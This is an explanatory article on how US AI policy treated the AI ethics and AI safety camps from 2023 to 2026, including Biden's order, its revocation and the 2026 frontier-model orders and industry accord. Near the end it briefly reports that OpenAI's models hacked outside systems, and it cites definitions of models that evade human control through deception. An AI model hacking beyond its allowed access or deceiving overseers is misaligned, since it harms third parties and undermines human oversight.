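# AI ethics and AI safety advocates under accelerationist politics in the United States after 2024

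## Who are the AI ethics and AI safety camps, and how did they get on before 2025?

In the United States, two groups of researchers and advocates want stricter rules for artificial intelligence. The AI ethics camp focuses mainly on discrimination, labour, surveillance and corporate power in systems already in use. The AI safety camp mainly worries about catastrophic harm from highly capable AI, including the possibility that people lose control of it. Both face opposition from accelerationists, the investors, executives and officials who want AI built as fast as possible and see most regulation as the main danger. The election of November 2024 gave accelerationists a strong position in the federal government. By then the two camps had been quarrelling in public for almost two years.

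### The camps and the people between them

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru is probably the best-known figure in the ethics camp. Google dismissed her in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology that later powered ChatGPT. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that by mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition against the dismissal. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, covers similar issues but focuses more on labour and corporate power. Its co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, argues on the institute's site that the spread of AI is holding down wages and harming the environment, and wants the public to have a say in whether and how anyone uses it. The camp usually calls for audits of deployed systems, disclosure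 of what went into them, protection for workers, and liability for automated decisions that go wrong.

On the safety side, the Future of Life Institute has been among the loudest voices for regulation. Its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to Fortune (2023). The Center for AI Safety in California, led by Dan Hendrycks, is another hub. The camp gained much standing when Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, took up its cause. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself nearer to this camp, explains its reasoning in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). Evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers can presumably build something more intelligent, perhaps within years. Unless such a machine's goals are close to human ones, it may pursue them at humanity's expense, and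 Häggström judged that no laboratory had a convincing plan for preventing that. The camp therefore calls for tests for dangerous capabilities, oversight of the largest computing clusters and money for technical safety research, and some of its members want a halt.

The camps disagree mainly about whether that chain of reasoning holds. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay that tries to calm both sides, says safety people think uncontrollable AI agents will eventually be possible if development continues, while ethics people consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Most of their other disputes follow from this one, including how to divide money and whether the other side is arguing in good faith.

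The essay also argues that the two camps are partly caricatures and that many people fit neither or both. One example is Alan Chan, then a doctoral student in Montreal. In 2023 he joined more than 250 signatories of a statement on AI harms from the FAccT community, which is built around the ethics camp's main academic conference, on fairness, accountability and transparency. The same year, he wrote as a safety researcher in Brauner and Chan's magazine article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, which argued that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Alondra Nelson, a former adviser in the Biden White House, also signed the FAccT statement. VentureBeat reported that she cited her policy working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserve urgent attention.

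### Accelerationism, preemption and two ways to regulate

Häggström names the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as leading accelerationists, who fear that excessive caution will slow or stop the benefits of AI. He notes that people have paired the three positions in every possible way. In a televised debate in June 2023 on whether extinction risk is real, LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and Tegmark, which put an accelerationist and an ethics advocate on the same side. The philosopher Émile Torres groups the safety camp with the accelerationists because both grew out of the same futurist movements and, in Torres's view, both ultimately want superintelligence. Häggström thinks ethics and safety people are natural allies against anyone who plays down risk. These pairings matter because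 they affect whom people trust in a coalition.

Two legal ideas, preemption and the moratorium, recur in the politics that followed. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law, so Congress can preempt state laws on a subject, either by replacing them with a national rule or by simply forbidding them. A moratorium is a ban of the second kind that lasts for a fixed number of years. Congress had passed no general AI law by the end of 2024, so preempting state laws without a national replacement would have left many AI systems with few specific rules.

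The other is the difference between regulating uses and regulating frontier models, the most capable models of their time. A law on uses limits how an employer, landlord or insurer may use an automated system to sort applicants, regardless of the underlying software. A frontier law puts duties on the company that develops the model, and legislators often decide which models it covers by how much computation went into training them. The ethics camp leans towards rules on uses because a crude scoring program can keep someone from getting a flat just as an advanced one can. The safety camp wants rules for developers because it considers a model that could help to build a weapon dangerous before anybody has assigned it a use. President Biden's executive order 14110 of October 2023 had provisions of both kinds, while California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, was a frontier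 bill.

### The pause letter

The quarrel that shaped relations between the two camps began on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose the halt if the laboratories would not. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, with independent audits. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Bengio signed it, and the number of signatures eventually passed 31,000.

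The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the demand was narrow and would not affect the use of systems already on the market, which were the ones that worried the ethics camp.

The letter also cited Gebru's paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in support. The paper had criticised the biases and environmental costs of large language models, and did not warn of digital minds outgrowing humanity. Gebru and her co-authors Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered on 31 March in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They located the harm in "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Longer extracts in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause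 on AI development* list the harms they had in mind: exploited workers, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in few hands. They also attacked the institute's attachment to longtermism, the view that what we do now should give heavy weight to the interests of the very many people who may live in the far future. They rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever the laboratories build, because they saw the race as a set of decisions "driven by the profit motive".

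Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant, which is a problem for anyone writing rules on frontier AI. Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper did not imply its authors supported the letter. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher the letter cited, did not fit well in either camp. She had argued that present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change without being superhuman.

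The two sides were closer on remedies than their tone suggests. The four authors said they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, and Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that they had proposed some of them, including watermarking, in their own paper. They complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned these recommendations out. Agreement on policies did not settle their dispute with the letter, which was over who gets to say what the danger is.

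### The charge of distraction

The ethics camp's complaint hardened after 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its more than 350 signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). Many in the ethics camp saw company heads' warnings about their own products as a manoeuvre. Nature's June editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that such talk is harmful because it feeds a race between nations, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation, and because it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender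 listed harms they said were going unaddressed: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care.

Safety people seldom asked the ethics camp to be quiet in return. Häggström says he expected to find the two sides accusing each other equally, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from ethicists. He is a partisan, however, and *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* records safety people calling ethics concerns dumb or mere status-seeking. The way one remark has often been quoted shows how the bad feeling has persisted. Hinton told Rolling Stone in 2023 that machines surpassing humanity were a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, though he added that those were already here and urgent to tackle. Häggström complains that Gebru and Torres cut the final clause when they quoted him. Silva (2026), in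 *Whose Safety?*, a critique of safety research for its neglect of racism, also omits it.

The charge assumes that total attention is fixed, so that one camp gains only what the other loses. Häggström notes that it could also grow, with alarm about extinction drawing people towards AI's problems in general. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) question the causal steps, arguing that ChatGPT itself is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment. They grant that extinction talk can distract when it is abstract and openly belittles present harm, and that executives who lobby for self-regulation may have the same effect.

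The best test so far of whether talk of existential risk distracts from present harms looked at the general public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI catastrophe, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe throughout. In one experiment, there was some sign that participants rated the impact of present harms lower after reading about catastrophe, but the effect disappeared in the next, larger experiment.

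The survey is decent evidence against the simplest version of the charge, but it covered only the public, and the ethics camp was mostly talking about regulators, funders and newspapers. Silva's count of 69,290 papers at ten leading AI conferences adds a little evidence. Safety work rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics work held between 5% and 7%. So safety did not grow at the expense of ethics overall, though the ethics share fell to 4.2% at the mainstream technical conferences.

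### A warning about lobbyists

By the summer of 2024 some observers thought the feud was doing practical damage. Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued on the legal site Lawfare that "doomers" (the hostile label for people who warn of extinction) and "ethicists" were "helping clear the field for tech lobbyists". In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (2024) they described members of Congress introducing dozens of AI bills that mostly went nowhere, while companies warned that rules would hand the lead to China. Accelerationists had already stopped distinguishing between the camps. Arnold and Toner quoted a venture capitalist's manifesto, popular in Silicon Valley, that listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy".

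Arnold and Toner proposed a common programme: more AI expertise in government, better methods for measuring what systems can do, independent auditors, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure by developers of high-stakes AI, and clear liability. Much of this was already in the pause letter, and much of it meets the reply's demand for transparency and accountability. But they saw a political obstacle, because the ethics camp's concerns with labour, race and the environment echo those of the left, while many safety advocates are closer to techno-libertarians or national security hawks. Their claim that the feud helped industry is plausible, but they cite no bill that failed because of it, and they concede that regulating over industry's objections was always going to be hard.

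### How rarely the researchers work together

Roytburg and Miller published the most detailed measurement of the divide, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, in late 2025. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to remove false matches, and kept 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

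In that network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within a camp. Links between the camps were rarer than chance would predict. Five steps from co-author to co-author connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest routes between them. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the figure for the shuffled network was 52.9%. 51% of the repeat authors count as "mixed", meaning their papers matched keywords from both lists, so many people evidently use both vocabularies even if they rarely write with someone from the other camp.

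A later study suggests that indifference is far more common than hostility, at least in print. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify 3,555 ethics and safety papers by how they treat the other field, and checked a sample by hand. They found that 95.4% did not engage substantively with the other field. Outright rejection appeared in 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers, 32 papers in all.

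These measurements of scholarship don't capture political alliances. Co-authors share methods and conferences, but political allies don't need to. In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute published a joint open letter with Encode Justice, a youth group that began by campaigning against biased algorithms. The letter asked for three federal policies to address AI's current and future harms.

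## What did revoking Biden's AI order do to the two camps' agendas?

President Biden signed executive order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the same month as that joint letter. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), opened with a single list of dangers that included discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weak competition and threats to national security. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it with a signature, as Donald Trump did on his first day back in office.

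### What each camp had in the order

The safety camp's main gain from the order was a reporting duty. Biden told the Commerce Department to impose it under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Developers of the largest models had to report what they were training, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), how they protected those weights, and how the model had performed in safety tests. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if it had learned mainly from biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The duty gave officials no power to block a model, so it fell well short of the pause that the Future of Life Institute had wanted.

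The definition of these models closely matched the camp's worries. It covered models that could make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to build, models that could find and exploit software flaws at scale, and models capable of "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The order's sections on civil rights and workers covered the ethics camp's concerns. The attorney general had to bring together the heads of federal civil rights offices to discuss algorithmic discrimination, and had to report on AI in sentencing, bail and policing. The health and agriculture departments had to advise states on using automated systems in benefit programmes, including how people could appeal to a human being. The housing department had to issue guidance on tenant-screening software. The Labor Department had to write hiring guidance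 for federal contractors and best practices for employers, covering surveillance and job quality.

Most of this produced only advice. The order's definition of an agency left out independent regulators, so Biden could only encourage the consumer finance and housing finance regulators to consider making lenders check their models for bias. Agency heads only had to consider encouraging employers to follow the practices the Labor Department recommended.

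Some of the order's provisions served both camps. It defined red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, as a search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as for misuse and unexpected behaviour. It also promoted watermarks on AI-generated material, which the pause letter and its critics had both favoured. In the firmest joint provision, Biden told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to set minimum safeguards for any federal use of AI that affected people's rights or safety. The safeguards were to include notice, monitoring, human review of adverse decisions, and checks for disparate impact, a legal doctrine under which a practice can discriminate through its effects, without intent.

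The two agendas barely overlapped in the order's reporting requirement. Until the government published testing standards, companies had to hand over any test results on bioweapons, software exploits, attempts to influence events, and self-replication, but not on discrimination.

### The revocation

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, order 14110, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), order 14148. It was the 59th item in a list of 78, a total Trump confirmed that March in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Order 14148 cited diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" as grounds for the revocations, but gave no reason specific to AI. It directed agencies to carry them out by ending "unlawful and radical DEI ideology". The list also included Biden's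 orders on racial equity and policing, which the civil rights section of order 14110 had relied on.

Trump gave his AI-specific reasons three days later in order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He called existing policies barriers to innovation and wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Cancelling an order doesn't automatically cancel the guidance and rules that agencies have issued under it. Trump therefore told his advisers to review everything done under order 14110, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "dominance" in AI. He gave OMB 60 days to rewrite its two memos on how agencies use and buy AI. In December 2025, he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework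 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Provision of order 14110 | Camp served | What happened by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers of large models and owners of large clusters | Safety | The duty ended with the order, and no federal rule replaced it |
| Government testing for dangerous capabilities | Safety | Continued at the renamed AI Safety Institute, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks |
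| Testing for discriminatory outputs | Ethics | Fairness disappeared from the institute's research agreements in March |
| Labelling and tracing of AI-generated content | Both | Disappeared from the same agreements |
| Civil rights guidance on justice, benefits, housing and hiring | Ethics | The instructions ended, and in April Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority |
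| Guidance to protect workers | Ethics | The instructions ended, though safeguards remained for AI used in federal employment decisions |
| Safeguards on agencies' own use of AI | Both | OMB rewrote them in April and kept most of them |

### Safeguards inside the government

OMB issued its new memos, M-25-21 on the use of AI and M-25-22 on its purchase, on 3 April 2025. The White House (2025) announcement quoted the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, who blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for slow adoption. The law firm Hunton listed a push for faster adoption and a strong preference for American products among the main changes.

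Yet M-25-21 (*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, 2025, in the AGORA policy database) preserved much of what Biden had asked for. The memo sets rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on civil rights, privacy, access to housing, credit or jobs, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. Face recognition in policing, crime forecasting, immigration risk scores, benefit decisions, and the hiring and firing of federal staff all count as high-impact unless an official documents otherwise. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews. It must then monitor the system, train its operators, ensure humans can intervene, and offer affected people a human review and appeal where appropriate.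 The agency must stop using any system that doesn't comply.

The safeguards have considerable exceptions. They don't apply to national security systems, intelligence agencies or small pilots. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", though the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver. The list of required practices omits the general duty, included in Biden's order, to tell people that AI played a part in a decision. It also refers to "unlawful discrimination" where Biden had referred to disparate impacts, a change that mattered more three weeks later, when Trump declared disparate-impact liability unlawful.

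The Federation of American Scientists considers the memo similar in its elements to Biden's version but more flexible and more dependent on each agency. That seems fair. Agencies had a year to document their compliance, so the safeguards were still largely a promise at the end of 2025. Some central oversight continued, since OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) required agencies to report every high-impact use individually.

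### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration placed the US AI Safety Institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to test advanced models and develop standards for them. None of its staff attended the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure that month, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*.

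In March NIST sent the institute's outside research partners a new cooperation agreement. WIRED first reported the changes, in an article that EMEA Tribune reprinted as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. The agreement dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of partners and added a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". It also dropped work on authenticating and labelling synthetic content. The trade magazine B&T noted that earlier agreements had encouraged researchers to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age and wealth. The ethics camp therefore lost a line of work, but the changes to the safety camp's agenda were, at this stage, mainly in terminology.

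On 3 June the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would remain part of the agency and serve as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that Lutnick wanted evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre would also look for malign influence through adversaries' AI systems. Lutnick's examples did not include loss of human control, which Biden's definition had listed alongside weapons and hacking.

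Advocates disagreed over how much had changed. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), of Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and competition. MacKenzie's group was right about the continuity of testing for weapons and cyberattacks. But a reporting duty no longer supported the centre's work, and its published priorities did not obviously cover either discrimination or runaway AI, which supports Carvao's reading.

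### The order against disparate impact

The ethics camp's heaviest loss came from executive order 14281, which did not mention AI. The White House (2025) published the order on 23 April 2025, making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Trump argued that the doctrine presumes discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes, and so pushes employers to balance their staff by race and discourages them from using useful tests of merit.

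The Supreme Court first recognised the doctrine in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company had required a high school diploma and aptitude tests, which excluded Black workers from better jobs at a higher rate. Nobody had proved that the company intended this, as the lawyers de Kervor and Levine recount. They now list algorithmic tools and credit-scoring models among the ways such discrimination happens. The doctrine is especially useful against software because a program has no intentions to prove. If a hiring system marks down gaps in employment, it may reject more mothers than fathers even though no one at the company wanted that.

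Trump told all agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. He also ordered reviews of pending cases on employment, housing and credit, and of existing court settlements. *Executive Order on Disparate Impact*, by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, pointed out that the order did not immediately change the law, since a president cannot repeal statutes or overrule courts. But enforcement depends heavily on agencies. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close its pending disparate-impact charges, which left workers to sue for themselves, and the law firm Benesch expected more private suits. In a court filing that the consumer group Public Citizen has published, one plaintiff argues that the commission's policy is contrary to law and that the commission skipped the required public consultation.

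Regulations changed more slowly. On 10 December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The law firm Jenner & Block noted in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What’s Next?* that the government may still treat unequal outcomes as a sign of intentional discrimination. The Department of Commerce (2026), CAISI's parent, made the same change in April 2026, and the Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June.

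### Were the two agendas unbundled?

Some evidence suggests that the Trump administration kept the safety camp's half of order 14110 and dropped the ethics camp's. The institute continued testing for biological and cyber risks, while its work on fairness disappeared. The administration also issued an order against disparate impact in April but took no comparable action against the study of dangerous capabilities.

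Unbundling describes what happened to the institute and to civil rights enforcement, but it oversimplifies what happened to the order as a whole. The safety camp lost the reporting duty, the strongest obligation Biden had placed on AI developers, and CAISI's stated priorities left out loss of control. The ethics camp kept safeguards on federal uses of AI, in a memo that puts rights and safety under one heading.

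There is also an objection in principle to separating the two. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators and the organisation around it, so testing a model alone cannot establish it. Dobbe was responding to the International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts, which classed both bias and loss of control as malfunctions. If Dobbe is right, an institute that studies only technical hazards in models will miss some dangers that the safety camp cares about too.

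The rights provisions fared worse overall, and hostility to diversity policy best explains their worst losses. Order 14148 justified the revocations partly by attacking DEI, and order 14281 attacked disparate impact, a legal doctrine that reached far beyond software. Rules on biased algorithms would probably have been weakened even if nobody in the White House had thought about AI. In July 2025 an order against "woke AI" extended the same hostility to the models the government buys. But this hostility doesn't explain why the reporting duty ended, and M-25-21 shows that the administration could accept civil rights safeguards when they avoided the language of disparate impact.

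Another explanation is that frontier testing survived because officials could recast it as national security. Britain offers a partial test of this. In February 2025 its Labour government, which had no campaign against diversity policy, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would no longer cover bias and free speech and would focus on cybersecurity and crime. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to no longer regard discrimination as a priority. So a turn to security can displace work on bias even without an American-style culture war. The comparison is limited because the British institute had always focused mainly on frontier risk. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts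 that British policy had concentrated on bias until ChatGPT raised concern about more powerful systems, and that the government set up the institute in response.

Appeals to national security did not reliably protect safety policy, however. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how governments and companies use the race with China as an argument against safety rules. When Lutnick announced CAISI, he complained, in remarks reported by MeriTalk, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The security argument could preserve a testing centre that was useful to the government and to industry, but in 2025 it did not preserve any duty on companies to report. It was still available when the White House issued new orders on frontier models in 2026.

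The frontier and civil rights sections of Biden's order gave separate instructions to separate agencies, which made it easier for officials to drop one without touching the other. The provision on federal uses of AI, which joined the two camps' concerns most tightly, survived with both halves largely intact. Joining them may have helped protect the provision, but it also had other support. M-25-21 cites acts of Congress and an order on trustworthy AI that Trump signed in December 2020. The separation between sections also does not explain which camp's half would suffer more.

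Most of the results fit a simpler pattern. The administration kept rules that bound its own agencies and a testing centre that served industry. It dropped or attacked rules that put obligations on private companies, such as those requiring AI developers to report their training runs or holding employers responsible for biased hiring tests. On this reading, accelerationist policy hurt both camps wherever they wanted to regulate companies, and hostility to diversity policy hurt the ethics camp further.

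Both camps therefore had reason to look to the states. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI. The ethics camp faced an extra threat there, because order 14281 had directed the attorney general to determine whether federal law could override state rules on disparate impact.

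## Why did the White House take up frontier safety again in 2026?

For more than a year after revoking Biden's order, the Trump administration treated frontier AI mainly as a race with China. David Sacks, a technology investor who served as Trump's AI czar in 2025, did much to set that policy. In the spring of 2026, the AI company Anthropic developed Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes Mythos as the first serious challenge to Sacks's doctrine that competition with China mattered more than catastrophic risk.

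### Mythos and the cancelled signing

Mythos worried the White House enough that officials considered overseeing frontier models before their release. An early plan gave the government 90 days to review each model. Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was a very long time in frontier AI and that the delay could let China catch up. Sacks had stepped down as AI czar by then, but Basu reports that he kept direct access to Trump and co-chaired the president's science council.

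Trump was due to sign an order in front of technology executives on 21 May, but called off the signing hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, attributes the reversal to concerns that Sacks reportedly raised. Trump told reporters he did not want to endanger the American lead over China (Fortune, 2026). He feared the draft "could have been a blocker" (The Washington Times, 2026). He signed an order on 2 June without a ceremony.

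It is hard to tell how much the objections changed the order. *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (Defense One, 2026) contrasts the signed order's 30 days of access with the 90 days in an earlier draft. But *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, the day after the cancelled event. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) also calls the shelved and signed versions nearly identical. The cut to 30 days may have come before 21 May, or it may have been one of very few late changes. Either way, the evidence of Sacks's influence is strongest for the length of the review and the delay in signing.

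### The order of 2 June

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (order 14409) is mostly about hacking. Trump gave three bodies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations, and to set a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The three are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

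They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This limited release is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure use the model early to strengthen their defences. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reported that the 30 days come before the limited release, not the public launch.

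Almost all of the order's requirements apply to the government. For example, CISA must issue binding directives on the security of federal networks, and the Treasury must form a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate finding and patching software flaws. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The government cannot use the order's frontier provisions as authority to require developers to obtain a licence, preclearance or permit.

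Biden's order required developers to report on their largest models, but not to hand them over. Under Trump's order 14409, officials may get to examine the model itself, but only if its developer agrees. The new order is also narrower, because its threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. It treats AI agents as tools that criminals might use and does not address agents that act against their developers' wishes.

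Commentators read the order in opposite ways. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, saw a fundamental change from the earlier hands-off approach, while Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) stressed what the order left out. Cameron is right that the White House now wanted to see frontier models before release, which it had shown little sign of wanting a year earlier. But the order placed no new duties on the companies that make them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes the approach as governing AI through security, infrastructure and procurement policy instead of creating a regulatory regime. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticised the order.

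### The accord of 29 September

By September, concern about what criminals might do with capable models had widened to include what the models might do themselves, because OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The researcher Jacob Coxon had also resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax" that month, but about two weeks later he gathered the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House to sign a safety pact.

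OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) sets out the main promises. The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and "alignment", meaning roughly whether a model does what its developers intend. They are to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outside evaluators are to assess the companies, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review internal reports on how well the controls work.

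The pact is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, though the text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. When asked about misuse, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch offenders. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The omission matters because the commission polices deceptive business practices and could in principle treat a broken public promise as one.

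The administration presented the absence of rules as a virtue. At the same event, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The executive order Trump signed that day dealt with terminology, telling federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. Congress was not about to set rules either, since Trump still opposed federal legislation and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete.

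On 3 December, the chairs of Trump's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for the accord's four central goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, and they also accepted deadlines for their internal controls. The deadlines make broken promises easier to notice, but the companies still hire the auditors themselves and would not break any law by missing a deadline.

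### Who checks the companies?

The obvious candidate for the job is the Commerce Department's testing centre, which by October had changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But it was short of money and stable leadership. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation. Since then the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has also been its acting director.

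Even before Fall left, the June order had given the centre no role of its own. It does not mention CAISI, and it includes the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, only as one of several bodies to consult. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that the company did not see it as a threat.

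On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, so the details remain uncertain.

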